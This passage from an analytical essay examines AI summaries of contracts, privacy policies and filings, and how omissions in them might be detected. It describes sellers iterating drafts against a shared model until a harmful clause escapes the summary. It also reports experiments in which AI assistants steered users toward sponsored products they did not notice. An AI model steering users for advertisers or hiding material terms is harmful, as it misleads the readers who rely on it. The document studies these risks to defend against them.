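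A company that only reorders paragraphs still gives everyone the same document. Every statement in it is true and visible, and there is no neutral order for the company to follow. It may put its growth plans before its debts to influence a model, or because it thinks shareholders care most about growth. Putting the main claim first is also standard advice for clear writing, so a ban on favourable ordering would catch many honest authors.

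Proving an effect would be difficult too. An investigator could reorder the report in several ways, have a model summarize each version, and check whether the warning about debts appears in only some of the summaries. The result might hold for one model but not another, and a software update could change it before the case reached a hearing. Even a clear effect would not show that the company intended it. An author who wants to mislead machines therefore runs much less risk with visible drafting than with hidden text.

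The best evidence of intent would probably come from the company's own files. Cao and colleagues mention reports that investor relations departments run draft disclosures through algorithms to see which version gets the best response. A company that tested ten drafts on popular chatbots and published the one whose summaries left out a warning would struggle to attribute the omission to chance. But an honest company could run the same test to find the caveats that summarizers lose and rewrite them before publication.

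## Who runs the summarizer, and what happens when many readers use the same one?

A discloser gains whenever a summary leaves out an unwelcome clause, and the company that runs the summarizer sometimes gains too. An omission misleads only some readers when they use many different summarizers, but it can mislead all of them when they use the same one. A discloser with access to that shared model can check before publishing whether it leaves the clause out.

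### Four arrangements

A summary can come from the discloser, an AI assistant the reader uses, a publisher or platform that adds it to the document, or a public body.

| Who supplies the summary | Who chooses the instructions | Who pays | Who gains from an omission, besides the discloser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discloser | The discloser | The discloser | Nobody |
| The reader's assistant | The assistant's provider and the reader | The reader or advertisers | The provider, if the discloser advertises with it |
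| A publisher or platform | The publisher or platform | Subscribers, advertisers or the discloser | The platform, if the discloser is its customer |
| A public body | The public body | Taxpayers | Officials who want to avoid a dispute with the discloser |

Someone who benefits from an omission didn't necessarily cause it, since models leave out important clauses without being told to. But an operator that benefits from such an error has less reason to look for it.

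Readers can't always easily tell which arrangement they are using. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft investigated opened the reader's own assistant, but the company behind the button had written the prompt.

### Companies that summarize their own terms

Pinterest and Kickstarter offer plain-language summaries of their terms, Meta explains its terms with video and interactive graphics, and Anthropic uses its own AI model to simplify its terms. *Do you trust me now?*, from the Terry College of Business, gives these examples and describes five studies by Tari Dagogo-Jack and Tim Samples at the University of Georgia. In the studies, people saw terms of use with or without plain-language summaries. Those who got the summaries trusted the company more and were more willing to share personal information with it.

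The summaries could also reduce trust. A company that offers one seems to be on the customer's side, but the summary may reveal that the company can use the customer's data however it likes. Dagogo-Jack and Samples warn of "privacy washing", in which a company uses friendly language and summaries to make people feel it can be trusted with their data.

The two effects give a company a reason to publish a summary and leave its worst terms out. TermSight showed that some company summaries have serious gaps. But a published summary is the same for everyone, so a journalist who finds a gap can show it to others. A summary in a private chat is much harder to criticize because only the reader sees it.

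### Platforms between the two sides

Docusign, whose software lets people sign contracts online, can show signers an AI summary before they sign. Docusign's *AI-assisted agreement summaries* describes the summaries as a way for signers to review documents faster and feel confident. Docusign advises customers who send contracts to use summaries for long agreements, such as leases, to "build trust and significantly improve your completion rates."

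A clear and accurate summary can help both sides. Their interests diverge when the summary would make the signer question a clause, because the contract may go unsigned. There is no evidence that Docusign shapes its summaries to prevent this. But if a platform judged its summaries by completion rates, leaving out an alarming clause could look like an improvement.

A publisher that sells to readers has a better incentive, because subscribers may leave if its summaries keep missing bad news. But the drop in analysts' accuracy after Bloomberg introduced its earnings-call summaries suggests that good incentives don't guarantee good summaries.

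### Assistants that carry advertising

An assistant the reader chooses doesn't automatically have a stake in the seller's contract. But its provider writes instructions the reader doesn't see, and the provider may earn money from the seller.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, to adults using the free version or the low-cost Go subscription. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads don't influence the answers and that it labels the ads and keeps them visually separate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system selects the ads and another writes the replies, and that by the end of August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

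OpenAI's ad rules don't mention summaries of an advertiser's contract or privacy policy. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) lists the official positions on advertising for ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's AI Overviews, Meta AI, Perplexity and Claude as of May 2026, and none of them covers such summaries either. Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of ads and not to let advertisers influence its responses. A ChatGPT user who wants a summary of an advertiser's contract has to rely on OpenAI's similar general promise about its answers.

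That promise would cover the summary if OpenAI keeps it, but a reader can't check this from one answer. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between what a model produces with a commercial intervention and what it would have produced without one. A reader can see a product plug in the answer but can spot an omission only by comparing the answer with the uninfluenced version, which the reader never gets. If ChatGPT left clause 88 out of its summary of the alarm contract, the cause could be the seller's advertising or an ordinary mistake.

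Experiments show that an operator could steer its users. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had models act as a travel-booking assistant for a website with airline sponsors. The models chose between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and another on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Ten open models recommended the expensive flight 46.9 percent of the time, and two older OpenAI models did so 53 percent of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1 percent for the open models and zero for the OpenAI models.

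People often fail to notice this kind of steering. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book with either a search engine or an AI agent. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored. With the search engine, 22.4 percent of people chose a sponsored book, close to the 20 percent that random choice would give. With the AI agent, 61.2 percent did, and most people didn't notice the promotion. A "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

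Both experiments tested recommendations rather than summaries, and neither shows that a major assistant treats its advertisers this way. The remedy that worked for flights may also work less well for contracts. Travellers already know to compare prices in the table, but the alarm buyer would have to think to ask for a row on what ends the right to a refund.

### Who is responsible for a wrong summary?

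A lawyer who reads a contract for a client owes that client loyalty and can be sued for careless work. The companies behind AI assistants accept much less responsibility. Loyal Agents, a project that wants AI providers to accept defined duties toward users, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as of April 2026. None of the four companies expressly accepted a duty of loyalty, and all four left users with the risk of relying on the output. Paying for a subscription made no material difference.

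Some terms also limit what a user could recover. Google caps its liability at $200 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. A buyer might keep a $900 alarm past the refund deadline because the free version of Gemini left out clause 88. If the buyer won a claim against Google and a court enforced the cap, Google would owe at most $200.

In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the terms of 86 AI tools, collected between January and May 2025, and found them similar across the market. The table shows how some common terms could affect someone misled by a summary.

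| Term | Share of tools | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes warranties | 97.7% | The provider doesn't guarantee that the summary is accurate |
| Makes users indemnify the provider | 87.2% | The user may have to cover the provider's costs if someone else sues |
| Voids negligence claims | 84.9% | The user can't claim that the provider was careless |
| Voids earlier promises | 67.4% | The user can't rely on previous statements about the tool |
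| Sends disputes to arbitration | 54.7% | An arbitrator decides most disputes instead of a court |

Courts may refuse to enforce some of these terms, but Newman and Sawicki note that even an unenforceable term can discourage people from making a claim.

European consumers get similar terms. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the terms offered to these consumers for six assistants in November 2025. None of the providers assured users that outputs would be accurate, and all made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the provider's requirements. The researchers object that the provider controls the model and gives users no way to understand or control how it produces an output.

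This division of responsibility largely defeats the purpose of a summary, because the reader has to verify the output, which may mean reading the document the summary was supposed to replace. But these are only the model providers' terms. Loyal Agents points out that a company building a service on one of these models can promise its customers more, so a service that specializes in reading contracts could compete by accepting responsibility for its mistakes.

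### How a few careful buyers can protect the rest

The informed-minority theory implies that individual readers don't need a perfect summarizer, as long as enough of them catch a bad clause to make it unprofitable. In *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979), Schwartz and Wilde argued that regulators should ask whether enough consumers compared offers to keep the market competitive, instead of continuing to ask whether the typical consumer was well informed.

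Schwartz and Wilde's example is a market for clothes dryers. Suppose each dryer costs a shop $200, the competitive price is $400, and buyers would pay up to $500. A shop that sells 100 dryers at $400 earns $20,000 above the cost of the machines, just enough to cover its fixed costs. If it raises the price to $500, it earns $300 on each dryer but loses every customer who compares prices. If a third of customers compare, the shop sells about 67 dryers and still earns about $20,000. If fewer compare, it earns more by charging $500.

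The example is about prices, which are much easier to compare than contract terms. Others had guessed at the share of careful buyers a market needs. Senator Douglas, who championed the Truth in Lending Act, thought 10 percent could keep lenders in check, while a national commission on consumer finance put the figure between a third and a half. Schwartz and Wilde note that neither justified its figure. Bakos and colleagues later found that the share of people who read software licences was far below both.

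Careful buyers protect the others only if both groups want broadly the same terms and sellers can't cheaply tell them apart. Schwartz and Wilde mainly considered buyers who already know roughly what to compare, such as a broad warranty with a narrow one. They wrote that economists had not yet worked out what to do about options buyers don't know exist. A summarizer could help with that problem too, by pointing out clauses buyers don't expect.

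Schwartz and Wilde suggest that where too few people compare offers, the state should consider making comparison easier. A public summarizer could do this, though no government seems to offer a well-known one for consumer contracts. It would not have to please advertisers, but any mistakes it made would reach everyone who used it.

### One model, many readers

An invented example shows how shared mistakes could affect a market. Suppose 100,000 people are considering the home alarm. Without clause 88, the seller earns $100 from each sale, or $10 million if everyone buys. The clause saves the seller an average of $20 in refunds per sale, raising its earnings to $120. If people who learn of the clause go elsewhere and everyone else buys, the clause reduces the seller's total earnings once more than about 16,700 people know about it.

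Two hundred buyers read the contract. Another 30,000 use a summarizer that reports the clause 90 percent of the time.

| Situation | Buyers who learn of the clause | Seller's earnings with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses a summarizer | 200 | $11.98 million |
| The summarizers' errors are independent | 27,200 | $8.74 million |
| All use one model, which reports the clause | 30,200 | $8.38 million |
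| All use one model, which misses it | 200 | $11.98 million |

If the errors are independent, about 27,000 summarizer users learn of the clause, and chance will rarely move that number by more than about 100. The seller would lose money by keeping the clause, so it removes the clause. The informed minority is now large enough to protect the 69,800 buyers who checked nothing.

If all 30,000 use one model that behaves identically for everyone, either all of them learn of the clause or none do. A seller that can't predict which will happen still has no reason to include the clause. With a 90 percent chance of discovery, its expected earnings are $8.74 million, the same as with independent errors, though the outcome is now uncertain rather than a predictable loss.

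But the seller can avoid the gamble by testing drafts on the model before publishing. Suppose each new wording has a separate 10 percent chance of escaping notice. The seller needs ten drafts on average, and with 22 drafts it has a 90 percent chance of finding one that works. It then publishes that version and earns $11.98 million, as if nobody had a summarizer. The model is still 90 percent accurate on ordinary contracts, but its users get no protection from this one. Arbel and Becher feared this kind of exploitation, which requires no false statement or hidden text.

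Testing wouldn't help the seller if errors were independent for each reader, because every wording would still reach about 27,000 people. Actual summarizers fall between fully independent and fully shared errors. Buyers give the same model different prompts, and its summaries vary somewhat between runs. A provider may also update the model without notice, so it might miss a wording in March but catch it in April.

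Using different models should also help, as it did with Spotify's terms, unless the models tend to miss the same clauses. There is little direct evidence on how often leading models do this.

Suppose the 30,000 buyers are split evenly between two models with independent errors. A wording now has only a 1 percent chance of escaping both. If it escapes just one, 15,200 people still learn of the clause and the seller earns $10.18 million, barely more than without the clause. The seller would need about 100 drafts on average to get one past both models. Writing that many would have been a lot of work for a lawyer, but a language model can do it quickly, so the second model offers limited protection against a determined seller.

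Sellers might also write longer contracts if AI makes them easier to read. Hoffman suggests in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* that if consumers can use AI to attack ambiguous wording, sellers may define terms more precisely and tighten every exclusion. Such contracts would be clearer on each point but longer, so readers would depend even more on what a summarizer selects.

### Many eyes

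A clause that the most popular model misses can still become known, because one person who finds it can tell everyone else. *Consumer Activism* describes how a small group of persistent customers, whom it calls "nudniks", can discipline sellers after the sale by complaining, posting reviews and filing lawsuits. They need only react when the company disappoints them, whereas the informed minority has to read the contract in advance.

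Suppose another 1,000 alarm buyers use less popular tools, which report the clause 90 percent of the time. Together with the 200 who read the contract, about 1,100 people learn of it. If each has a one in 500 chance of posting a warning, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will. A competing alarm company has an even stronger motive to publicize the clause. It could run the contract through ten models and advertise that its own refund survives activation. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, Arbel and Becher expect smart readers to increase competition over terms in some markets even if few people use them.

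This is a good reason to doubt that a seller could hide a harsh clause from a large market for long. But the warning has to reach buyers before they sign, and the 2007 browsing records suggest that shoppers hardly ever look for outside information about terms. An assistant that searches the web while summarizing a contract could show them the warning anyway, if its task includes checking the contract's reputation.

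A public warning is also most useful when everyone gets the same contract. Schwartz and Wilde assumed that sellers couldn't cheaply identify careful buyers or draft separate terms for them, and AI could make both easier. A website that recognized an AI agent could offer better terms to that agent's user, and a model could write a slightly different contract for every other buyer. A warning about clause 88 might then be useless to the next buyer, whose contract has the same exception in different words under another heading.

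## How can anyone tell what a summary left out?

To find an omission, someone has to start from the source, decide which parts matter and look for each of them in the summary. Checking each sentence of the summary against the source won't reveal a missing clause, because the summary has no sentence about it to check. Researchers have built tools that start from the source, mostly for medical records. They find more omissions than a simple request to look for gaps does, but they still miss many.

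### Faithfulness and coverage

Suppose the home alarm contract has ten important clauses, and a summary makes 12 statements about it. All 12 are accurate, but they cover only seven of the ten clauses. The summary scores 100 percent on faithfulness and 70 percent on coverage. If the service deletes a doubtful statement to protect its faithfulness score, coverage stays the same or falls.

Coverage is also harder to check. A reader can test the 12 statements by finding the passage behind each one. To measure coverage, the reader first has to judge all 120 clauses to identify the ten important ones.

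In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested a model on the easier check, finding errors in statements. With only the 11 percent of the source most relevant to the statements, the model found 98 percent as many errors as it did with the full text. An omitted clause is likely to be in the other 89 percent.

A coverage score also treats all important clauses alike. If the three missing ones deal with delivery times, support hours and the company's address, 70 percent may be good enough. If one of them is clause 88, which ends the right to a refund on activation, the buyer will misunderstand the refund. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of medical tests for language models, describes models that covered most low-stakes items but often left out urgent ones, such as the need for emergency care. It recommends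 capping the whole score if an answer omits even one safety-critical item.

### Why models overlook gaps

Models have trouble identifying missing text even when the task is simple. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, averaged an F1 score of about 70 percent. Three of the models scored more than 99 percent when they had to find lines inserted into poems instead.

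The researchers suggest that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Scores rose considerably when they put a visible marker at each gap. Current models would probably do better at comparing two copies, but a summary is harder to check because it leaves out or rewrites almost every sentence of its source. The checker has to decide which of hundreds of differences matter.

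### A test with clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) tested this harder case with AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a recorded consultation. A second model, called a judge, usually checks the note against the transcript and reports problems.

The researchers made notes with a known omission by listing the facts in each transcript, correcting the note until it contained them, and then removing one fact from a copy. The main test used 293 copies with a fact removed, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 complete notes.

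The first test measured how often a judge scored a flawed copy lower than the complete note. Guessing would give 50 percent. Across eight versions of the judge, the figure was 79 to 94 percent when content had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent, close to guessing, when content was missing.

A natural remedy is to tell the judge to look for omissions. Fox and colleagues compared three wordings of the instructions for a judge they already used in production.

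| Instruction about omissions | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original: omissions are not errors | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| Original line deleted | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Instruction to report omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% |

Deleting the line that excused omissions didn't help. The explicit instruction helped, but the judge still missed about three quarters of the incomplete notes. If 300 of a clinic's 1,000 notes were incomplete, the best of the three judges would flag about 77 incomplete notes and 85 complete ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong.

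### Turning one vague question into many precise ones

Fox and colleagues restored some of the model's lost ability to detect omissions by having it list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note. Asking a model "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to look for.

They tried two versions. In the first, a series of model calls lists the facts without access to the note, grades their severity, and then checks the note for each one. It flags the note if any critical fact is missing. In the second, a single prompt tells the model to list the facts and check for them, with enough room to reason.

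| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged | Cost per note | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series of calls | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score |

In the clinic with 1,000 notes, the series of calls would flag about 74 incomplete notes and 19 complete ones. It would find about as many incomplete notes as the best of the three simple judges, with less than a quarter of the false alarms.

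A list of facts helped more when each fact got a separate answer. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, it ranked the incomplete note lower 63 percent of the time, up from 57 percent without the list. With a separate answer for each fact, the figure was 79 percent.

Averaging the separate answers lost much of that gain. Complete notes averaged 95.3 percent of the listed facts and incomplete ones 92.9 percent, a small gap because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the score. Flagging a note if any critical fact was missing caught 2.7 times as many incomplete notes as using a cutoff on the average, at the same false-alarm rate. An alarm buyer would likewise learn more from "the summary doesn't mention clause 88" than from a coverage score of 97 percent.

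Even the better methods missed most incomplete notes, and they almost always failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the series of calls flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. A checker could make a similar mistake with a contract summary. If the summary mentions activation in a bullet about installing the alarm, the checker might count clause 88 as covered, even though the buyer learns nothing about the refund.

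The methods also gave more false alarms on real notes from commercial scribes, flagging 22 percent and 44 percent of notes that an earlier review had cleared, though some of these may have had real omissions that the review missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's cutoff, it found 32 percent of the incomplete notes with 5 percent false alarms. A service that checks contract summaries would similarly have to set its cutoff using real ones.

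Most of the results come from one model, GPT-5.4, which usually answered without reasoning first. A Gemini model did better on single notes but was still much worse at finding omissions than additions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found a similar weakness in a test of medical chatbot answers. On one collection, the best judge ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one only 56 percent of the time.

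### Learning what experts include

Any check for omissions depends on a judgement about what is important. The system in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, November 2026) learns to make that judgement from summaries that doctors wrote. The researchers trained a small model on records from 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the notes the doctor's summary would reflect.

The system uses three quantities:

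- Salience is the probability that a doctor would include a sentence's content in the summary, given the whole record.
- Coverage is 0 if the AI summary lacks the content, 1 if it reflects the content indirectly, and 2 if it states it directly.
- The review budget, K, is the number of sentences the system checks, starting with the most salient.

OmitEHR flags every sentence in the top K that has a coverage of 0. The table applies this rule to five clauses of the alarm contract, using invented scores.

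| Clause | Salience | Coverage | Result if K = 3 | Result if K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund (clause 12) | 0.90 | 2 | Covered | Covered |
| Price rises | 0.85 | 2 | Covered | Covered |
| Arbitration | 0.80 | 0 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Activation (clause 88) | 0.35 | 0 | Not checked | Flagged |
| Address for notices | 0.10 | 0 | Not checked | Not checked |

A larger budget finds clause 88 but also gives the reader more to review, and some of the extra flags will be trivial.

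The hospital test used a budget of 100 sentences. Two doctors reviewed the top ten flags for each of 25 AI summaries, without knowing whether each flag came from OmitEHR or from a comparison system in which GPT-5-mini judged importance. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.32 from the comparison system. Both doctors confirmed an average of 2.84 from OmitEHR and 0.68 from the comparison system. OmitEHR took under 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, depending on the model that checked coverage.

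These figures show how many flags were useful, but not how many omissions the system missed. To find that out, the doctors would have had to read every record in full, about 580 sentences each. There is reason to expect many misses, because the 100 most salient sentences contained only about half of those that the researchers' labels marked as belonging in the summary. The test covered only one hospital, and the AI-written explanation beside each flag may have influenced the doctors.

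### From hospital records to contracts

This kind of check is in some ways easier for contracts. The alarm contract has only 120 clauses, so a budget of 100 would cover most of them. Thousands of customers may also sign the same contract, so one careful check could serve them all, whereas each patient's record needs its own.

But hospitals have decades of expert summaries to learn from. Consumers rarely pay a lawyer to summarize a licence or an alarm contract, so a comparable collection would be hard to assemble. Lawyers may have written many summaries for companies, but they wrote them to address a company's questions rather than a household's.

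A system trained on past summaries will also favour the kinds of clauses that experts usually mention. Readers most need to know about unusual clauses, which have few precedents in those summaries. Clause 88 is also hard to detect because its importance depends on clause 12. OmitEHR can use the rest of the record when it scores a sentence, but this improved its ranking only slightly.

The biggest difference is motive. A nurse writing a note has no reason to make an allergy look unimportant, but a seller may profit if clause 88 looks routine, and can rewrite the clause until the checker gives it a low score.

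### What a statistical guarantee covers

Neither OmitEHR nor the judges guarantee that omissions stay below a set rate. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a cutoff from examples with known answers. The method selects whole sentences from the source instead of writing new ones.

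The user chooses two numbers. Beta is the share of important sentences that the summary should keep, and alpha is the share of documents for which the method may fall short. The guarantee is:

P(share of important sentences kept ≥ beta) ≥ 1 − alpha

With beta at 80 percent and alpha at 20 percent, the method would work on contracts as follows:

1. Experts mark the important sentences in 100 contracts.
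2. A model gives every sentence an importance score.
3. For each contract, software finds the highest cutoff that would still keep 80 percent of the marked sentences.
4. The software sorts these 100 cutoffs from lowest to highest and picks the 20th.
5. In a new contract, it keeps every sentence that scores at least that much.

The new contract also has a highest workable cutoff, though nobody knows it. If the contract is the same kind of document as the other 100, its cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places in the order. The chance that it falls below the 20th cutoff is 20 in 101, or 19.8 percent. In the remaining 80.2 percent of cases, the summary keeps at least 80 percent of the important sentences.

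This holds even if the model's importance scores are poor, but poor scores force a lower cutoff and a longer summary. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scoring model and the same settings, the method removed 37 percent of the sentences from earnings calls, although experts had marked only 10 percent as important. At that rate, the alarm contract would shrink from 12,000 words to about 7,600, which still takes half an hour to read.

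Summaries of the calls requested directly from a model were much shorter, but only 55 to 70 percent of them kept the share of important content that the researchers had asked for. Kuwahara and colleagues also had a model rewrite the selected sentences more briefly. These summaries were about as short as the directly requested ones and covered more of the important content, but the guarantee no longer applied because the rewriting could drop some of it.

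The guarantee also does not rule out the mistake that would hurt the alarm buyer. It counts important sentences without regard to how they depend on each other, so a summary could keep clause 12, lose clause 88 and still meet the 80 percent target. Up to one document in five may miss the target, and nothing shows the reader which ones.

### When the discloser adapts

The guarantee assumes that the documents are exchangeable, meaning that the new contract and the 100 examples were equally likely to have come in any order. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that real uses often violate this assumption, for instance because data change over time.

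A seller can deliberately word a clause so that the summary leaves it out. Suppose the cutoff is 0.40 and clause 88 scores 0.55, so the summary keeps it. The seller tries new wordings until the score drops to 0.35, then publishes that version. The people who wrote the 100 example contracts weren't trying to beat this scoring model, so those contracts no longer indicate how the method will perform on the seller's contract. The guarantee may still hold for ordinary contracts while failing for this one.

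*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) proposes a fix for predictions that people try to manipulate. The user describes the possible manipulations in advance, applies them to the examples and sets the cutoff based on the worst result. For contracts, this could mean rewriting each important clause in many dull ways and lowering the cutoff until the summary keeps every version.

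The repair would make summaries longer, and it protects only against rewrites similar to those the user anticipated. Csillag and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the real manipulation differs more from the anticipated ones. A seller could use a language model to search for a wording that nobody anticipated.

### Marking the gaps instead of lengthening the summary

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves an ordinary AI summary unchanged and highlights source sentences that are probably important and missing from it. A related guarantee limits the average share of omissions that the system fails to highlight.

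This worked well for short documents, where the system highlighted less than a third of the source. For three collections of longer documents, it had to highlight 62 to 72 percent. Most of these documents still had at least one omission that it didn't highlight.

The system helped doctors in a small trial of 75 reviews. Working alone, the doctors found 50.4 percent of the omissions. When they used the system, its highlights and their own together covered 79 percent, and a review still took about 11 minutes. The trial measured which omissions came to the doctors' attention, so it doesn't show that the corrected summaries were better.

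### Four practical safeguards

Ordinary readers can't run a statistical calibration, but a summarizer could offer them simpler checks. The table shows the estimated extra reading time these checks would add to a 15-bullet summary of the alarm contract, assuming a speed of 250 words a minute. Reading the whole contract at that speed would take 48 minutes.

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Extra reading |
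|---|---|---|---|
| Links from each statement to its source | Fabrication and distortion | Omissions | 6 minutes |
| Fixed list of questions | Omission of expected terms | Unusual terms | 2 minutes |
| Comparison of two models | Omissions by one model | Omissions by both | 3 minutes |
| List of what was cut | Clauses with no bullet | Conditions lost within a bullet | 4 minutes |

The estimates are based on four different reading tasks. The reader opens one 100-word clause per link, reads 20 answers of 20 words each, reads a second summary of 300 words plus five disputed clauses, or reads ten words about each of 105 omitted clauses.

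Links are useful because readers need the source to verify a summary. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. Without the source, all three did only slightly better than chance at finding unsupported statements. With it, even the weakest judge did better than the best judge had without it. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint also reduced false alarms. But a link under the refund bullet would lead to clause 12, which fully supports the bullet, so the link wouldn't reveal what the summary left out.

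A fixed list of things to check is the best use of the reader's time, as long as it shows each answer separately. It can be general, like the 34 clauses that Xie and colleagues took from privacy law, or specific to a product, with questions such as "What can end my right to a refund?" Someone who knows which terms cause harm has to write the list, and if it is public, a seller could read it and put harmful terms where it doesn't look.

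Comparing two models helps when their mistakes differ. Fox and colleagues developed two methods that caught partly different notes. Together they flagged notes from 84 of 112 consultations, compared with 77 for the better method alone. When two summaries disagree, the reader or a third model should check the contract, as in the audit of rival summaries that Lee and colleagues tested on company filings. Judging one summary by the other can backfire. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge a correct reference summary along with the source news article removed most of the benefit of having the article.

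Only a list of what the summary left out can reveal a missing clause that nobody thought to ask about. The summarizing model shouldn't write this list from memory, because it might overlook the same clause twice. Instead, software can number the clauses, require each bullet in the summary to cite the clauses it uses, and list every clause that no bullet cites. The list marks each omission with visible text, much like the markers that helped models in the test by Fu and colleagues.

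The heading "Activation" would mean little to a buyer, so each entry should describe what the clause does. Software could also start the list with omitted clauses that refer to a clause the summary cites. Clause 88 mentions clause 12 by number, so it would appear near the top if the summary cited clause 12. A seller could avoid this by writing "any right of return" instead of the number, and a model would then have to recognize the connection.

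The fixed questions and the list of cuts together would add about six minutes of reading, and few buyers would spend that time on every contract. A consumer organization or the company that runs the summarizer could do the reading once for each standard contract and show buyers only the clauses the summary should have included.

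## What should the law require of long documents and of those who summarize them?

Few readers will check a summary for missing clauses, so lawmakers have to decide how much of that work to give the companies that write long documents and how much to give those that summarize them. A group of European researchers has proposed longer privacy policies because machines can now read them, while the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wants shorter company filings. Less law covers the summaries, and who pays when an independent AI assistant misdescribes someone else's contract is unsettled.

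### Longer privacy policies for machine readers

Przemysław Pałka and four colleagues argued for longer policies in *No More Trade-Offs. GPT and Fully Informative Privacy Policies*. The GDPR requires companies to tell people which data they collect, why, on what legal basis, for how long, and who receives them. Article 12 also requires a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language." These demands conflict because each purpose for each type of data needs its own entry. In a sample policy the researchers wrote for Orderoo, an invented food delivery company, the email address alone takes up seven spreadsheet rows.

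Pałka and colleagues argue that the demand for brevity gives companies an excuse. A company that would rather not list everyone who receives its customers' data can say it was trying to keep the policy short. In their earlier studies, they found no privacy policy that met every requirement.

They propose that the law require complete policies, ideally in a standard format, and relax the requirement that consumers be able to understand them unaided. Other parties could then use language models to answer each person's questions. *Make Privacy Policies Longer and Appoint LLM Readers* (2025), a later version, keeps the core of the proposal.

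To test the idea, the researchers pasted a prose version of the Orderoo policy into ChatGPT in autumn 2023 and asked it six questions, ten times each. The short prompt contained only the question, and the long one also told the model to omit nothing. The table shows how many of the ten answers were correct. GPT-3.5 scored the same with both prompts.

| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, long prompt |
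|---|---|---|---|
| What data does Orderoo process about me? | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Why does it use my email address? | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Who receives my location? | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Which data does it process by consent, and why? | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| What data does it share with Facebook? | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Does it share my data with insurers? | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The questions about consent and Facebook were harder because the answers are scattered through the policy. GPT-4 got Facebook right every time but usually gave an incomplete list for consent, even when told to omit nothing. On the location question, it wrongly named Cloud711, a storage company that receives every type of data except location, because it applied the general pattern to the one exception.

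Current models would probably do better. The researchers also designed a spreadsheet version of the policy, with columns for the purpose, legal basis and storage period. Anyone could answer the consent question by filtering one column, without a language model. They didn't test the spreadsheet, but it may be the more useful part of the proposal.

A longer policy can still be vague. European guidelines give "We may use your personal data to develop new services" as an example of poor practice, yet companies still write this way. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examined language model providers' privacy policies. Such policies often rely on "may" and "might", according to Help Net Security's *LLM privacy policies keep getting longer, denser, and nearly impossible to decode*, so readers can't tell when a practice will apply to them. A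 summarizer can't tell either. A standard table would make missing disclosures easy to spot, but a regulator would still have to compare the completed entries with what the company does.

The proposal could also hurt people without a good summarizer, who might get hundreds of rows instead of the short notice they read now. People with a summarizer would still depend on its accuracy, and Dewri concluded that models' gaps in interpretation keep them from being an authoritative way to understand a policy. Lawmakers could require the full table and keep the plain notice. That would remove the companies' excuse without taking anything from human readers, though someone would still have to decide what belongs in the notice.

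### Shorter company filings

The SEC is moving the other way. In January 2026, its chairman, Paul Atkins, opened a review of Regulation S-K, which sets out much of what US public companies must disclose. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he cites a 1976 Supreme Court opinion in support (Atkins, 2026). He has also warned against burying shareholders in "an avalanche of immaterial information" (quoted in JD Supra's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*).

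Several proposals followed. In May, the SEC proposed letting companies report results twice a year instead of every quarter (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*). Another proposal would let all but the largest companies leave out their explanation of executive pay and the ratio of the chief executive's pay to employees' pay, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026).

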